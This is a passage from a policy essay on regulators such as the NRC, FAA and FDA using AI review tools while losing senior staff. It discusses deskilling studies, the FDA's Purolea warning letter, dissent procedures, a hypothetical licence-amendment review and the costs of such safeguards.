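American regulators are adopting these tools while losing many of the people who could check them. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell said the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and added 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Many of those who left were senior experts, and he expected "interns and fellows" to replace them.

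The White House's proposed 2027 budget would cut another 196 full-time employees from the NRC, or 7% of its staff. This implies a total of about 2,800, so a net loss of 451 people is large. The budget would also cut funding by 24.2% for the NRC's inspector general, whose office could audit the agency's tools from outside.

In fiscal year 2025, the FAA hired 338 safety inspectors and lost 424, AVweb reported. It hired 60 safety engineers and lost 91. Based on the headcounts in the agency's workforce plan, about one in ten inspectors and one in eight engineers left that year. The FAA planned to hire 351 inspectors and 90 engineers in fiscal 2026, but if departures continued at the 2025 rate, those hires would not replace everyone who left.

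The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). The agency was rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions after layoffs and early retirements the year before. It is unclear from this total how many of the jobs were for scientific reviewers.

These figures do not prove that reviews have become worse. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, assured the senators that there would be no "rubber-stamping". But even a conscientious new reviewer is likely to be a weaker check on a tool than an experienced one. In the earlier example, a tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs. If an experienced reviewer catches 15 of them and wrongly overturns three correct outputs, eight errors remain. If a new reviewer catches eight and wrongly overturns 15 correct outputs, 27 errors remain, more than if nobody had checked.

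Senior staff also write the answers that the technical team uses to test the tool, and they can do the work without the tool if a vendor withdraws it. A tool such as SimplifAI can preserve only what they wrote down, and files usually record a senior reviewer's conclusions but seldom what first made the reviewer suspicious. A good tool may still help newcomers do better than they would alone. But an understaffed agency risks relying on its tool most when it has the fewest people who can recognize the tool's mistakes.

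### Whether people lose skill when they use AI

The remaining experts may also get worse at working unaided. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had begun using software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

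The fall may have other causes. Patients were not assigned at random, and the doctors did far more examinations in the second period (1,382, including those with the software, compared with 795), so they may have been more rushed. With the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the earlier 28.4%. Unless the software made them worse while it was running, something else probably changed too, such as the mix of patients. Six months of data also can't show whether a loss of skill would last.

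Research on pilots suggests that mental skills fade before manual ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still scan instruments and handle the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Licence review consists almost entirely of mental work of this kind.

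*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, reports a later experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and did not finish the task significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write the code. A single short task cannot show how skills develop over a career, but the result is a warning for an agency that replaces senior engineers with newcomers and gives them an assistant in their first week.

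The Ministry for Regulation cites another study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), as evidence that relying on AI can erode judgement over time. The study supports that claim only weakly. It followed 54 people writing short essays, only 18 of whom returned for the final session, and much of its evidence comes from measuring brain activity rather than the quality of decisions.

This research justifies a small precaution, although none of it concerns safety regulators and it does not establish how fast a licence reviewer would lose skill, if at all. Each reviewer could do one file in 20 without the tool, and the agency could compare the reviewer's findings with a colleague's. In 2013 the FAA similarly encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions. The CAA's *Strategy for Regulating AI and Advanced Automation in Aerospace* (2024) includes plans to examine "skill degradation"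 among people who operate autonomous systems. The CAA also plans to audit its own staff's readiness for AI, and those audits could easily include a test of what staff can do without it.

### What the FDA demands of a drug maker

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs, had too little expertise to notice what its AI left out. It used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. FDA investigators who visited in October 2025 found that it had never validated its manufacturing process, meaning it had not shown that the process reliably produced what it should. The company replied that it had not known of this legal requirement because the AI agent had never told it.

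In a warning letter dated 2 April 2026, the FDA cited Purolea for overreliance on AI (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). If Purolea resumes production, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". A drug maker's quality unit has the legal authority to reject a batch. The letter also lists insects and filth in the building and a failure to test products for microbes, so AI was far from the company's only problem.

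BioSpace reported that this warning letter seems to be the FDA's first to explicitly address AI in drug manufacturing. James Boiani, a lawyer it quoted, considered the letter a traditional enforcement action over the use of software in place of human oversight. He seems to be right, since the FDA relied on existing manufacturing rules.

The FDA's wording leaves open how thorough a review must be. *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the acting head of the agency's drug centre said the reviewer must be an expert. The article asks whether a company may review less if it has shown its tool is reliable. It predicts that, without an answer, quality staff will review everything heavily because they could be blamed for a violation.

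The manufacturing rules do not bind the FDA's offices, but it is fair to ask whether the agency would pass the same test. It probably does better than Purolea did on expertise, because a toxicologist who uses Elsa to summarise a study knows what a toxicology study should contain.

The FDA does not seem to have announced any independent equivalent of a quality unit for Elsa, with the power to reject its output and no stake in meeting the reviewer's deadline. The agency also provides less evidence than it asks of others. It told Purolea that the company's response was inadequate partly because it lacked supporting documents, and faulted the company for trusting its suppliers' test certificates without establishing that the tests were reliable. Yet the FDA published no evidence with its own assurance that its experts verify what Elsa produces, and outsiders cannot tell how far the agency relies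 on a vendor's own tests.

Inside the FDA, a reasonable version of the Purolea rule would cover any output that ends up in a decision, and would require the agency to keep proof that the output was checked. Applying the rule literally would be absurd, because a separate unit would have to clear every search. The CAA has accepted that it must hold itself "to the same standards we expect of industry" when it uses AI.

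The investigators learned about the missing validation by visiting the plant and asking questions. If they had only read Purolea's AI-written procedures, with or without a tool's help, the procedures might have looked complete.

### Protecting people who disagree

An expert's judgement is of little use if her manager can ignore it without any record. The NRC has long had formal ways to prevent this. An engineer who has worked on a document can refuse to concur and file her reasons, and management has to respond in writing. If she objects to an established agency position, she can submit a differing professional opinion. A panel then examines it, with at least one member chosen from a list she proposes. A senior manager makes the decision, which she can appeal.

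Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this process in 2013. He argued that new evidence about nearby earthquake faults put the plant outside the terms of its licence, and that it should shut down until its owner showed the plant could withstand the shaking. The agency rejected his view, and did so again on appeal in 2014, but it had to answer him in detail, and the public could eventually read both sides. A reviewer who thought a search tool regularly missed pump failures could presumably use the same process to challenge the agency's reliance on it.

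The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards checks the staff's work from outside. Congress gave it a statutory role in 1957, and its members, mostly senior engineers and scientists, advise the commissioners directly. In 2020, the committee drew attention to a possible flaw in a small reactor designed by NuScale. In some accidents, water that had lost its boron, which absorbs neutrons, might flow back into the core and restart the chain reaction. A check for missing documents would not have found this problem. NuScale changed the design, and the committee was satisfied.

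The committee's position weakened in May 2025, when President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and to focus its reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. The Atomic Energy Act at the time required the committee to review applications to build or operate a power reactor, but licence amendments only if the commission referred them. Under that minimum, most amendments would never reach the committee.

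The president's order did not mention the process for differing professional opinions, but the agency can change that process without asking Congress because it rests on an internal directive. There seem to be no recent public figures on how many staff use it, and a low number could mean that people agree or that those who would have objected have left. If the reports of retaliation at the FAA over SMART are true, a form for recording dissent would not have been enough to protect the employees involved.

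### One licence amendment from receipt to appeal

Suppose a reactor's owner sends an imaginary regulator a 600-page application to test an emergency cooling pump every 24 months instead of every 18. The regulator's procedure loosely resembles the NRC's, with added rules for its machine-learning tool.

| Step | Who acts | What the tool may do | What goes on file | Who can stop the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
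| Receipt | Project manager | List parts that seem to be missing | Application, list, tool version | Project manager, after checking each gap herself |
| Assignment | Branch chief | Suggest similar past cases | Reviewer's name and hours | Reviewer, if the hours are too few |
| Technical review | Mechanical engineer | Search, compare and summarise | Her first notes, prompts, answers, documents opened | Engineer, by asking the owner for evidence |
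| Second review | Another engineer | Nothing | His separate finding on the critical point | Either engineer, by refusing to concur until management responds |
| Drafting | First engineer | Turn her notes into prose | Drafts and her changes | Agency lawyer |
| Decision | Division director | Nothing | Signed reasons, any dissent, a note on the tool's part | Director, by sending the file back |
| Appeal | Hearing board | Search the record for either side | Testimony and ruling | Board, and then a court |

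The tool finds nothing missing. The project manager checks several required items herself and accepts the application. The branch chief gives a mechanical engineer enough hours to read the main test records.

She reads them before she opens the tool's summary. In the last three tests, the pump's vibration was 4.0, 4.9 and 5.8 millimetres per second, and the limit is 7.0. The vibration has been rising by 0.9 every 18 months, or 0.05 a month. At that rate, it would reach 6.7 after another 18 months and the limit after 24. The tool's summary correctly states that the pump met its limit in every test, but it omits the trend.

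She reports the omission to the technical team. The team suspends the tool for this kind of summary while checking other files, and she continues her review without it. She also asks the owner about the trend. The owner replies that a new sensor reads too high, but sends no calibration record.

The second engineer receives the test records and the question, but not the first engineer's conclusion or the tool's summary. He thinks three readings are too few to establish a trend and would approve the change for one cycle. When they compare findings, neither persuades the other, so his written dissent goes to the director with the draft.

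The director questions both engineers and asks which findings depend on the tool. None do, because the case rests on the test records. She refuses the amendment on the grounds that the owner must show the longer interval is safe and has not explained the readings. She also responds to the dissent. In her letter, she tells the owner that staff used the tool to search the application and draft the text, and which version they used.

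The owner appeals and asks for the tool's log. The agency hands over the log, and it shows that the disputed summary favoured the owner. Both engineers testify. Meanwhile a laboratory has tested the sensor and found that it reads 0.9 too high. The owner had installed the sensor just before the last test, so the true reading was 4.9, the same as in the previous test. Even if vibration rose again at the earlier rate, it would reach only 6.1 after 24 months. The board sends the case back and the director grants the amendment.

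The regulator has lost its case but was accountable throughout. The owner knew which fact to dispute and could get the sensor tested. The director can defend the refusal on the evidence she had. The technical team adds the file to its private test set to check that the next version of the tool reports a trend like this one.

### What the procedure costs

Suppose a review like this takes 200 hours without the tool, and the tool saves 60 of them: 25 on finding past cases, 20 on reading and 15 on drafting. The safeguards take 26 hours: ten for reading the critical records first, eight for the second engineer, six for checking the tool's citations and two for keeping the file. If testing and auditing the tool takes 1,500 hours a year and the agency handles 250 amendments, that adds six hours to each. The net saving is 28 hours, or 14%, instead of the 30% a vendor might advertise.

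A regulator with only 50 amendments a year would spend 30 hours on testing and auditing for each one, which would reduce its saving to four hours per amendment. It would do better to share the testing with other regulators or to wait.

These numbers are invented, and a real agency should collect its own before it promises faster reviews. If managers count all 60 hours as saved, the staff have 140 hours for 166 hours of work, excluding testing and auditing. The staff will probably drop the steps that nobody notices, such as reading the records before reading the summary.

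Agencies also need reliable figures for the workload they hope to reduce. The CAA states on its website that it receives tens of thousands of occurrence reports a month, but its chair told ministers that it received 60,000 in the whole of 2024, or about 5,000 a month. At five minutes a report, 60,000 a year would occupy about three full-time staff, while 20,000 a month would occupy about 12. A sorting tool that saves enough staff time to justify its testing at the higher volume might not do so at the lower one.

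Delay can also do harm, because an owner who wants to install a better pump has to keep using the worse one until the review ends. Nieh told the senators that America urgently needs more energy, and some of the NRC's critics call its traditional licensing slow and expensive. The full procedure is therefore justified only where a missed fact could hurt someone, so an amendment that corrects a company's address does not need a second engineer.
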